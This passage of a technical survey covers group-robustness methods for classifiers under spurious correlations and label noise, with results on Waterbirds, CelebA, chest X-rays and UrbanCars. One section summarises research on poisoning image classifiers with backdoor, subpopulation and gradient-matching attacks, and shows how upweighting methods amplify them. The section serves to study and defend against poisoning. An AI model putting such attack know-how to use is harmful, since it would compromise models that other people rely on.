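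*Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) points out that making the first model robust to noise isn't enough either. A robust model's prediction still differs from a wrong label, so the mislabelled example goes into the error set. This kind of robustness can even make the error set worse, since a model that had memorised the wrong label would have left the example out.

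The paper instead corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. KNN-RAD combines this step with RAD, the last-layer method from the experiments on random errors in group labels. It works well if most neighbours have correct labels, which is less likely in a small group.

### Weights from a small clean set

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, from October 2026, avoids both loss and entropy. Its method, POTER, weights each training example by how well it matches a small reference set with correct class and group labels. It has five steps:

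1. Build the reference set from validation images. In the standard version, these are the bias-conflicting ones, which for Waterbirds means 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land.
2. Turn all images into feature vectors $\phi(x)$ with a network pretrained on general photographs. This network has never seen the task's labels, so wrong labels can't affect it.
3. Within each class, find the cheapest way to move the training images onto the reference images.
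4. Compute from the solution a price $f_i$ for each training image, and give the image a weight proportional to $\exp(-f_i/\tau)$, where $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ.
5. Scale the weights so that both classes have the same total, cap the largest ones, and train one network with ERM.

The third step is an *optimal transport* problem. For a class with $n_k$ training images and $m_k$ reference images, it is

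$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert\phi(x_i)-\phi(x'_j)\rVert^2\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_k},\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=\frac{1}{m_k}$$

Each training image is like a pile of sand, each reference image is like a hole of fixed size, and $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of sand that goes from pile $i$ to hole $j$. The value $f_i$ measures how much the total transport cost would rise if pile $i$ were slightly larger. It is high for an image that is far from every reference image, and for an image in a crowded region, because the nearby holes are already full. In practice, a small added term makes the problem faster to solve.

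The crowding matters, since replacing the prices with plain distances to the five nearest reference images lowered worst-group accuracy on clean Waterbirds from 90.9% to 76.7%.

POTER's weights don't balance the data completely. Applying its average weights for the four Waterbirds groups to the group sizes reduces the correlation between bird and background from 0.87 to about 0.27. The individual weights also vary a lot within each group, which lets POTER give a mislabeled image less weight than a correctly labeled one with the same label and background.

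The next table gives worst-group accuracy when every training label has the same chance of being wrong. AFR, one of the methods compared, retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model predicts poorly.

| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
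| AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

Group DRO loses 18 points on Waterbirds when 10% of the class labels are wrong, even though it has the background annotations. If it defines its groups with the noisy class labels, about 350 landbirds on land end up in the group "waterbirds on land", which has only about 50 correctly labeled images. Accurate background annotations then don't keep mislabeled images out of the group that needs the most weight.

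POTER clearly outperforms the other methods on Waterbirds. On CelebA at 20% and 30%, it is less than two points ahead of END's published results, which the researchers copied because END's code wasn't available. On CivilComments at 30%, the methods that don't use group DRO are within two points of one another. AFR still performs well there because tuning on the validation set selected nearly uniform weights, which effectively turned off its upweighting of difficult comments.

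The researchers then restricted the wrong labels to the bias-conflicting groups in Waterbirds and to blond men in CelebA. They compared only KNN-RAD and POTER in this setting.

| Wrong labels within the affected groups | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 88.1 | 72.6 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.0 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 78.3 |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 79.4 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 63.7 |
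| CelebA, POTER | 90.6 | 87.6 | 87.2 | 84.8 |

At the highest rate, only about 144 of the 4,795 Waterbirds labels (3%) are wrong. KNN-RAD performed much better with 480 wrong labels spread over the whole dataset, so the overall error rate is a poor measure of the damage. A team that checked a random sample of 100 labels would find about three mistakes and might conclude that the data are clean.

Concentrated errors also have a different effect from evenly spread ones. A waterbird on land labeled "landbird" fits the spurious correlation, so each mistake removes an exception and adds an example that supports the shortcut. POTER can catch these images fairly easily, because its reference set for landbirds contains only landbirds on water, and the mislabeled images differ from those in both bird and background.

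Evenly spread errors are harder to handle with the standard reference set because most of them affect bias-aligned images. For example, a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird has the same background as the reference waterbirds. This may be why the researchers used a different reference set for those experiments, with equal numbers of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting images in each class. A user would have to choose between the two reference sets without knowing what kind of errors the data contain.

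POTER doesn't need many clean labels. With a tenth of the reference set, about 60 images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 89.8%. The reference labels can contain some mistakes. When the researchers flipped 30% of them, about 60% of the reference "waterbirds" were really landbirds, yet accuracy fell only to 82.5%. Using the whole validation set without group labels gave 89.3%, but that set is balanced across backgrounds, which an ordinary sample from a biased collection wouldn't be. The researchers leave open what happens when a group is missing from the reference set.

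*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* also uses a small clean set, but uses it to estimate how the loss on the clean groups would change if a given training example counted slightly more. It then adjusts the example's weight accordingly. Giving more weight to a correctly labelled waterbird on land should lower the loss on its group, while giving more weight to a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird should raise it. Unlike the loss on a training example, which measures only the size of an error, this estimate also reflects whether learning from the example would help.

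### Random flips and real mistakes

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers flipped labels at random, at least within a group. Real annotators are more likely to mislabel an image that is hard to read. This is a problem for END in particular, because a blurred image of a bird has high entropy and is also more likely to be mislabeled. The theorem about entropy rules this out by assuming that every label is equally likely to be wrong. KNN-RAD might also perform worse, since similar images could share the same wrong label.

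Oh and colleagues ran one test on errors they hadn't added themselves. The task was to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, using measurements that were noisy because they came from different experimental conditions. The spurious shortcut is to use only the drug or only the protein, which lets a model do fairly well. On Davis, one of the two datasets, the squared error on the worst group was 0.86 for ERM, 1.20 after upweighting the 500 examples with the largest errors, and 0.79 for END. The harm from upweighting by error fits the image results. END's advantage over ERM is smaller than the variation between ERM's runs, so it is weak evidence that entropy helps with real noise.

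### Planted examples

An attacker who can add examples to a training set can choose ones that a model finds hard. Such examples are called *poisons*. Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues (2024), in *Like Oil and Water*, tested whether methods that look for rare groups pick up poisons as well. They used Just Train Twice and the clustering method GEORGE with three kinds of attack:

- A *backdoor* attack teaches the model to misclassify any image that contains a certain visual pattern.
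- A *subpopulation* attack lowers accuracy on one chosen group.
- A *gradient matching* attack makes the model misclassify a few specific images, using poisons that have correct labels and only slight changes.

Poisons made up 1% of the training data, or 2% for the subpopulation attack. On Waterbirds, the error set of Just Train Twice contained at least 98% of the poisons, about 95% of the waterbirds on land and about 5% of the bias-aligned images. To isolate the effect of upweighting, the researchers compared the normal method with a version in which they removed every poison from the error set. The poisons stayed in the training data at ordinary weight.

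| Method, data and attack | Attack success, normal (%) | Attack success, poisons not upweighted (%) | Worst-group accuracy, normal (%) | Worst-group accuracy, poisons not upweighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, CelebA, backdoor | 97.7 | 0.3 | 79.3 | 79.2 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, backdoor | 20.4 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 81.4 |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 31.4 | 0.8 | 61.6 | 82.3 |
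| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds, gradient matching | 20.0 | 13.3 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 15.8 | 0.4 | 77.3 | 79.3 |

The backdoor attacks almost always failed without the extra weight. On CelebA, the attack succeeded on nearly every image when the extra weight was used, but worst-group accuracy was the same with and without it, so a team that monitored only worst-group accuracy wouldn't have noticed the attack. The gradient matching result is much weaker evidence because each of the three runs had only five target images, so the difference between 20.0% and 13.3% is one image out of fifteen. In a larger test with 100 targets, the success rates were 8.6% and 5.6%.

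Better group annotations wouldn't necessarily have helped. The backdoor poisons in Waterbirds had land backgrounds and the label "waterbird", like the rarest genuine group, and there were almost as many poisons as genuine examples in that group.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that loss can't reliably separate poisons from genuine examples of a rare group. If a first model gives landbirds on land an average probability of 0.98 for the correct label, copies of those images with the label flipped get an average of 0.02. As long as every genuine group has a higher average than that, the flipped copies have the highest loss, and any loss threshold low enough to include the rare group also includes them. The proof requires the probabilities to vary little within each group. To guarantee that a poison has a higher loss than a genuine example 90% of the time, their standard deviation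 can be at most about 12% of the gap between the two averages.

Under those assumptions, however, the poisons form a separate group with the highest losses, so a second, higher threshold could exclude them. The result therefore applies only to methods that upweight everything above a certain loss, as most do. In practice, nobody would know where to put the second threshold, and real exceptions can be just as hard to learn as poisons.

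The two lines of research disagree about whether selecting examples by uncertainty avoids bad data. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect uncertainty-based methods to select poisons too, because hard examples tend to be uncertain. Oh and colleagues found that selecting by entropy largely avoids wrong labels if the first network hasn't memorised them. The experiments don't resolve the disagreement, because END was tested on random errors and not on poisons.

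### Defences that delete rare examples

Defences against poisoning have the opposite problem. EPIc, the main defence in the 2024 experiments, repeatedly deletes training examples whose gradients are unlike those of other examples. It removed poisons and waterbirds on land at similar rates, but removed far fewer of the common images.

On a 10% sample of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41% when EPIc ran normally and 55% when the researchers prevented it from deleting any blond men. Average accuracy was 94% in both cases. On the full dataset, the corresponding worst-group accuracies were 43.6% and 45.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. Deleting rare examples may do the most damage when there are few of them to start with.

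The researchers then tried to combine the two approaches on Waterbirds. EPIc flagged suspected poisons, and Just Train Twice left the flagged images out of its error set. EPIc flagged more images when it ran for longer.

| Images left out of the error set | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 20.4 |
| Flagged by EPIc, stopped at epoch 3 | 76.5 | 14.8 |
| Flagged by EPIc, stopped at epoch 5 | 73.4 | 6.7 |
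| Flagged by EPIc, stopped at epoch 7 | 42.3 | 0.9 |
| All the poisons and nothing else | 81.4 | 0.5 |

Reducing the attack's success to below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, because by then EPIc had flagged most of the exceptions as well as the poisoned examples. The last row shows that both goals can be met if one can tell these two kinds of examples apart, but doing so requires information that neither the loss nor the gradients provide.

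Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest using a small, carefully checked set of clean examples with enough members of every group. They add that such a set is hard to collect, because someone has to find the rare examples and check that none are poisoned. POTER's results with 60 reference images suggest that the set could be small if the only errors are accidental. An attacker who knows how the weights are computed could try to plant images that resemble the reference set, and experiments with random label flips don't test for this attack.

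## Studies of real image and text collections with several spurious attributes

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which attribute was spurious because they had chosen it or built it into the data. But hospital and website records include only some attributes, such as a patient's sex, and a network can use several shortcuts at once. Groups based on these records can therefore be imperfect even if every record is correct.

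### The gap between the sexes in chest X-rays

Networks that diagnose disease from chest X-rays often do better on one sex than the other. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, tested whether the mix of men and women in the training data explains this. They used two public collections, NIH ChestX-ray8 and CheXpert, with one X-ray per patient. Their training sets had 0%, 50% or 100% women, and the test sets always had equal numbers of men and women.

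Rebalancing did not remove the gap between men and women in how well networks detected pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. On NIH images, the networks did better on men even after training only on women, while on CheXpert images they did better on women. Some researchers had suspected that the gap arose because breast tissue hides part of the lungs, so Weng and colleagues cropped the lower two fifths of every image. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. A biological cause would also not easily explain why the gap changes direction between collections.

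Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a better explanation by clustering the X-rays according to the network's own features. They compared the clusters with the best and worst predictions and saw that these differed in how many images showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. The network was also more confident that a patient had a pneumothorax when the image showed a drain, for both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease. Existing annotations gave the share of images with drains:

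| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, no pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures could explain why the gap changes direction. In the NIH collection, a larger share of men than women with a pneumothorax have a drain, which points to the correct diagnosis. In CheXpert, a larger share of men than women without a pneumothorax have a drain, which points to the wrong diagnosis. On CheXpert, a classifier based only on the presence of a drain would have an AUC of about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women.

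Olesen and colleagues then tested the network on CheXpert images in which drains were equally common in men and women. The difference between the sexes was significant in the ordinary test set (p < 0.001) but not in the balanced one (p > 0.1).

The table also shows why weighting by sex could not have helped. Sex and diagnosis divide the CheXpert images into four groups. Drains appear in 50.2% to 50.5% of the images in the two groups with pneumothorax, and in 14.7% to 23.0% in the two without it. These ranges don't overlap, so no weighting of the four groups makes drains independent of the diagnosis. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* modeled its semi-synthetic datasets on this case.

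For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the best and worst clusters differed in how often ECG wires appeared. Among patients without the disease, Olesen and colleagues found wires in 95% of the images they checked from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Among patients with the disease, they found wires in 50% of the images from the worst cluster and 99% of those from the best. This is consistent with a network that uses wires as a sign of disease, but the evidence that wires explain a gap between the sexes is weaker than for drains because it doesn't include a test set balanced for wires.

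Even for drains, the evidence about cause is incomplete. Balancing the test set changes which patients are in it, and patients with drains may differ from the others in other ways. Olesen and colleagues point out that the best and worst clusters also differed in the patients' other illnesses. Patients with drains might also have larger pneumothoraces that are easier to see. Isolating the effect of the drain would require adding it to an X-ray or erasing it, then checking whether the prediction changes. The balanced test also does not show that reweighting by drains would repair the network, because it only evaluates an existing network and does not train a new one.

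### Skin images with the right groups and the wrong weights

Annotating the drains in the X-rays may not be enough. Kumar, Shrestha and colleagues (2023) had annotations of this kind for two collections of skin images, and found in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* that group DRO could still upweight the wrong groups.

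In the first collection, ISIC, the task is to tell malignant from benign lesions. Many benign images show a bandage, but no malignant ones originally did. Kumar and colleagues pasted bandages onto a small number of malignant images, so the rare group is artificial although the correlation is real. ERM correctly classified 55.6% of the malignant test images with bandages. Fixed weights that gave all four groups equal shares raised this to 59.3%, and group DRO raised it to 76.3%.

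However, group DRO had given most of its weight to the two groups without bandages. It averages the loss within each group, so even a very small group counts as much as a large one from the start. The network soon had a low loss on the malignant images with bandages. The images without bandages then had the highest loss, probably because the network had to judge the lesion itself. Adding the correction for small groups from the original group DRO paper moved the weight to the malignant images with bandages, and accuracy on them rose to 80.3%.

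Just Train Twice reached only 55.0%. Malignant images with bandages made up between 1.05% and 2.75% of the examples it selected for extra weight, so this group could not have received more than 2.75% of the total weight, whatever the upweight factor. Most of the first model's mistakes were on lesions that are hard to classify for other reasons.

The second collection, Fitzpatrick, has three diagnoses and six skin types, giving 18 groups. About 15% of the images of the two lightest skin types show malignant lesions, compared with about 10% for the two darkest. Conditions that are not tumours (non-neoplastic) are more common in the images of dark skin. The table gives the AUC for the groups that this pattern should affect most.

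| Method | Malignant, light skin | Malignant, dark skin | Non-neoplastic, light skin | Non-neoplastic, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.878 | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| Fixed weights | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.780 | 0.853 |
| Group DRO | 0.868 | 0.848 | 0.788 | 0.825 |
| Group DRO with correction | 0.852 | 0.877 | 0.782 | 0.788 |

All three weighting methods made the network better at detecting malignant lesions on dark skin. None clearly improved the detection of non-neoplastic conditions on light skin, where the changes were about as large as the variation between runs. Group DRO with the correction nearly closed the gap between light and dark skin for these conditions, but only by making the network worse on dark skin, so the gap alone would be a misleading measure of success.

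Kumar and colleagues suggest that bias remained because the groups with the lowest performance weren't the ones that break the correlation. A method that prioritises poorly performing groups would therefore give little extra weight to the bias-conflicting images.

### Classes with hidden subclasses

A model can perform poorly for several reasons within a single diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues examined three X-ray tasks in which one label covers several kinds of case (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). They call this *hidden stratification*.

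A network detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the fractures. On a collection of bone and joint X-rays, a model's AUC was 0.91 overall but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. This subclass was common, making up 43% of the abnormal cases, but a radiologist who reviewed the images found that the original labels had marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal.

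The third task was detecting pneumothorax in the NIH collection. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a chest drain and 0.77 for cases without one. This difference matters because a patient without a drain usually has not been treated yet.

Only the drains involve a spurious correlation. Giving more weight to subtle fractures might help the network learn them, but giving more weight to degenerative joint disease would also give more weight to its wrong labels. An error set would mix all these cases, as the experiments with mislabeled images showed under more controlled conditions.

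Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find the subclasses by clustering the network's features. For pneumothorax, 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. For the bone X-rays, the clusters barely separated degenerative disease (8% and 12%) or metal implants (26% and 29%). According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), training encourages networks to discard variation irrelevant to the task, which is a reason to expect such misses. This shouldn't hide a shortcut that the network uses, because the shortcut has to affect its features, but it could hide differences in image quality that cause errors.

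Hand annotation is also an imperfect check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in their NIH test set, but the share was below 50% in the annotations that Olesen and colleagues used. Olesen and colleagues cite this disagreement as a reason for caution.

### Correcting for one shortcut when there are two

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called UrbanCars to test what happens when a team has correctly annotated one shortcut but doesn't know about another. Each image shows a car against an urban or country background, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow next to it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training data, the background and the object each independently match the type of car 95% of the time.

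The training set has 4,000 images per class, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023). Within each class, the background and the object both match the label in 3,610 images, only the background doesn't match in 190, only the object doesn't match in 190, and neither matches in 10.

Li and colleagues trained models with several methods, using annotations of both attributes or only one. They reported how far accuracy on each kind of image fell below accuracy on data like the training set. The next table shows the accuracies calculated from these differences.

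| Method and annotations | Only background wrong (%) | Only object wrong (%) | Both wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO, both attributes | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO, background only | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object only | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Subsampling, both attributes | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Subsampling, background only | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
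| Subsampling, object only | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |

When group DRO used only background annotations, the network did better on images with the wrong background but 17 points worse on images with the wrong object. When it used only object annotations, the network did better on images with the wrong object but worse on images with the wrong background.

Grouping images by car and background separates the backgrounds cleanly, but each group still contains both urban and country objects. An urban object appears in 95% of the images in each of the two urban-car groups and in 5% of the images in each of the two country-car groups. Weighting these four groups can therefore remove the correlation between background and car, but whatever the weights, the object still predicts the car as well as before.

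This explains why the second shortcut remains, but not why accuracy falls on images where that shortcut doesn't hold. Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls because the network relies more on the shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a linear model in which each feature adds a fixed amount of evidence.

Suppose the car contributes 2 points towards the correct class, and the background and the object each contribute 3 points towards whichever class they match. If only the object matches the wrong class, the total is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the prediction is right. Once the network stops using the background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the prediction is wrong. The object's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer cancels it out. If both match the wrong class, the total rises from −4 to −1, so the worst case improves even as another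 group gets worse.

Some of the UrbanCars results fit this explanation well. After subsampling by background, the network correctly classified about 56% of the images with the wrong object, whether the background was right or wrong. ERM got 86.4% with the right background and 28.4% with the wrong one, which also averages to about 57%. Subsampling therefore moved errors from images with the wrong background to images with the right one, without making errors noticeably more common overall. Subsampling by object, however, lowered average accuracy on images with the wrong background from about 55% to 32%, so in that case the network did seem to rely more on the background.

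Alavi also checked the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. This experiment removed shortcuts by editing the training images instead of weighting groups. Varying the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, a loss that worst-group accuracy alone would not have revealed.

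Methods that infer groups from a first model have the same problem, because networks don't learn all shortcuts at the same speed. After one epoch on UrbanCars, the ERM model's predictions agreed with the background on 82.6% of the validation images and with the object on 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. When Li and colleagues used the errors after one epoch as the error set for Just Train Twice, accuracy was 87.8% on images where only the background didn't match the class and 82.6% on images where only the object didn't. With the error set from the second epoch, these figures were 71.3% and 89.3%. Each error set helped with one shortcut but made the network worse than ERM on the other.

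Alavi repeated the comparison in 2026. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2%, and group DRO, which used group labels, reached 80.5%. Just Train Twice again closed the gap for the background but widened the gap for the object.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points. The images were otherwise unchanged, so the watermark must have caused the difference. The chest-drain case lacks this kind of test.

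The evidence on repairs is weaker for ImageNet than for UrbanCars. Changing the texture of the training images made the network less dependent on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for ERM. The validation set has only 50 cartons, so that six-point difference is three images. Just Train Twice was slightly worse than ERM on all the measures of watermark, texture and background use, so it reduced reliance on none of the three.

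### How quickly the groups multiply

Annotating every shortcut solves the problem in principle, and on UrbanCars it helped group DRO a great deal. But the number of groups doubles with each additional binary attribute, so two classes and $k$ attributes give $2^{k+1}$ groups. If each attribute independently matches the label 95% of the time, a class with $n$ images has on average $n\times0.05^k$ images where none of the attributes match the label.

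| Spurious attributes | Groups | Images per class with every attribute wrong, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 200 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.025 |

Subsampling is the first method to lose accuracy. When both attributes were annotated, it could keep only 10 images from each of the eight UrbanCars groups, 80 in total, and its accuracy on data like the training set fell to 71.1%. Group DRO, which keeps all the images, still reached 91.6%.

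Alavi's test used four shortcuts, each matching the label 95% of the time, in a task of telling cats from dogs with 4,000 training images per class. Worst-group accuracy was 0% for ERM, 0.2% for Just Train Twice and 34.4% for group DRO. The animal's shape alone supports an accuracy of about 73%, so the task was possible, but the rarest groups had few or no images to upweight.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) studied 1,507 real images of follicles in rat ovaries. The label depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but size is an easier clue because growing follicles are usually larger. Even the smallest of the four groups, small growing follicles, has 117 images. With perfect group labels, group DRO raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 65.9% to 79.2%. Bender and colleagues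 warn that such methods scale badly to several spurious attributes, though each of their datasets has only one annotated attribute.

### Overlapping groups in online comments

In text, one example can belong to several groups. A comment about Black women mentions two of the eight identities that the CivilComments dataset tracks. The standard evaluation therefore uses 16 overlapping groups, one for toxic and one for non-toxic comments about each identity. Group DRO requires every example to belong to exactly one group, and separating every combination of the eight identities and the toxicity label would take 512 groups, many of them probably empty.

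Liu and colleagues instead trained group DRO in 2021 on four coarse groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity at all. They then scored it on the 16 overlapping groups. ERM's accuracy on some of these groups shows what the coarse groups combine:

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments (%) | Toxic comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 96.3 | 57.4 |
| Muslim | 89.4 | 62.1 |
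| White | 84.7 | 68.6 |
| Black | 74.6 | 74.6 |

ERM misses many toxic comments that mention Christians and wrongly flags many harmless ones that mention Black people. The four coarse groups combine these identities, so group weights can't correct the two in opposite directions. Giving more weight to toxic comments that mention any identity should reduce the first kind of error but could make the second more common.

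Group DRO nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy from 57.4% to 69.9%. The coarse groups may not be responsible for this gain, because Just Train Twice (69.3%) and balancing toxic and non-toxic comments did about as well without any identity groups in training. An earlier version of group DRO, whose groups recorded only whether a comment mentioned Black people, did 0.3 points better than the version whose groups recorded whether it mentioned any identity.

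Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from giving toxic comments more weight. ERM is too easy a baseline for this dataset, so testing whether identity groups add anything would require comparing a model that uses them with one trained on balanced classes.

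## Comparisons of proposed repairs

Reweighting can fail for several reasons, and a repair for one may not fix the others. GC-DRO separates examples within mixed groups, RAD handles noisy group annotations, and END and POTER keep most mislabeled examples from getting extra weight. Other repairs address inaccurate group inference, images that fit two groups, changes within a group, or the lack of group labels. Scores for these repairs are hard to compare across papers. On Waterbirds, for example, Just Train Twice has a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% in its original paper but 83.8% in a 2024 comparison, and many papers report differences between methods that are smaller than this 2.9-point gap.

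### Training a classifier for the spurious attribute

Just Train Twice treats a bird classifier's mistakes as a sign of a misleading background. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, train a classifier for the background itself, without any background labels. Their method, GIC (group inference via data comparison), relies on two properties of a spurious attribute. The attribute usually agrees with the label in the training data, and the strength of this agreement changes in data with a different mix of groups. GIC therefore needs a second dataset with such a mix, the *comparison set*, and proceeds in four steps:

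1. Run all images through a pretrained network and keep their feature vectors.
2. Train a single-layer classifier on these vectors to output a guess $\hat a$ for the spurious attribute. Reward it for agreeing with the label on the training data.
3. At the same time, reward it if the relation between guess and label differs between the training data and the comparison set.
4. Form groups from each training image's label and guessed attribute, and pass them to a method such as group DRO.

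The second and third steps share one objective,

$$\min\ H(y,\hat a)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat a)\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y\mid\hat a)\big)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy between label and guess on the training data, and $\gamma$, which was 5 or 10 in the experiments, sets the importance of the difference.

On Waterbirds, GIC used the validation set as its comparison set. Waterbirds make up 22% of the birds on either background there, but in the training data they make up 85% of the birds on water and 2% of those on land. The KL term is about 0.37 for a classifier that guesses the background perfectly. A classifier that recognises the bird agrees with the label even more often, but its KL term is zero because its guess corresponds to the same label in both datasets. The KL term therefore steers GIC towards guessing the background.

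The comparison set doesn't need class labels. When they are missing, Han and Zou replace the label in the KL term with the feature vector and prove that the new term is never larger than the original. The proof assumes that images in the same inferred group have the same distribution of features in both datasets. This assumption may hold for the true groups but isn't guaranteed for groups inferred by a partly trained classifier.

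CelebA is a harder test because its training and validation sets have almost the same mix of groups. Even for a classifier that predicts gender perfectly, the KL term is only about 0.0002, calculated from the published counts. GIC still did well there, so something other than comparing the two sets must explain most of its success. One possibility is that its single-layer classifier, trained for at most 20 epochs, is too weak to fit many exceptions. Han and Zou also found that GIC did better on CelebA when they made the two mixes more different.

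In these 2024 experiments, GIC's recall for the minority groups was above 60% on all four datasets and above 80% on coloured digits, CelebA and CivilComments. Its precision, which Han and Zou plot without listing values, was higher on almost every dataset than the precision of groups inferred from ERM's mistakes or by EIIL, an older inference method.

### The same groups under different training methods

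Han and Zou then used the inferred groups in four training methods. Group DRO, subsampling and upsampling change how much each image counts. The fourth, *mixup*, trains the network on blends of two images that share either a label or a spurious attribute, but not both. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent when GIC uses the labelled validation set as its comparison set.

| Source of the groups | Group DRO | Subsampling | Upsampling | Mixup |
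|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ERM's mistakes | 75.6 | 79.4 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| Waterbirds, EIIL | 77.2 | 81.9 | 81.3 | 85.7 |
| Waterbirds, GIC | 80.2 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| CelebA, ERM's mistakes | 77.2 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| CelebA, EIIL | 81.7 | 82.8 | 84.8 | 84.9 |
| CelebA, GIC | 82.1 | 86.1 | 87.2 | 89.4 |

GIC's groups gave the best result in every column, but on Waterbirds the training method mattered at least as much. Switching from group DRO to mixup with GIC's groups raised accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 4.6 points for replacing groups based on ERM's mistakes with GIC's groups under group DRO.

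The methods also differ in how much they lose when inferred groups replace the true ones. Han and Zou list 89.9% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA for group DRO with true groups, so it lost about 10 points on Waterbirds and 5 on CelebA when it used GIC's groups. Mixup reached 89.2% and 89.3% with true groups, and lost about 3 points on Waterbirds and nothing on CelebA with GIC's.

GIC's mistakes on CelebA suggest why. Women placed among the men made up 91.7% of its gender errors, and most of these women had short hair or wore something that hid their hair. The inferred group of blond men therefore includes short-haired blond women. Suppose that GIC finds 80% of the 1,387 blond men and that 91.7% of its gender errors among blond people are also women placed among the men. The inferred group would then contain about 3,100 women and 1,100 men. Weighting the groups equally would give real blond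 men about 7% of the total weight, compared with 0.9% in the original data and 25% if the groups were correct.

Han and Zou argue that such errors can help mixup. Blending a long-haired blond woman with a long-haired blond man preserves the long hair, so blond hair and long hair remain correlated. If the network relies partly on hair length, it is better to blend the long-haired woman with a short-haired blond woman. But the evidence for a benefit is thin. On CelebA, mixup did only 0.1 points better with GIC's groups than with the true ones, well within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, where GIC often mistakes water scenes with trees or greenery for land, mixup did worse with GIC's groups. The results support the weaker claim that mixup tolerates these errors better than reweighting does.

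### EIIL and the first model's mistakes

EIIL (Environment Inference for Invariant Learning), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel proposed in 2021, divides the data into two *environments* in which a trained model behaves as differently as possible. It needs no comparison set. The method draws on the idea from invariant learning that a model that relies on the right features should need no adjustment between environments.

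One way to measure the need for adjustment is to multiply the model's scores by a factor $w$ and see how the loss changes near $w=1$. For two classes, with $y=\pm1$ and score $f(x)$, the derivative is

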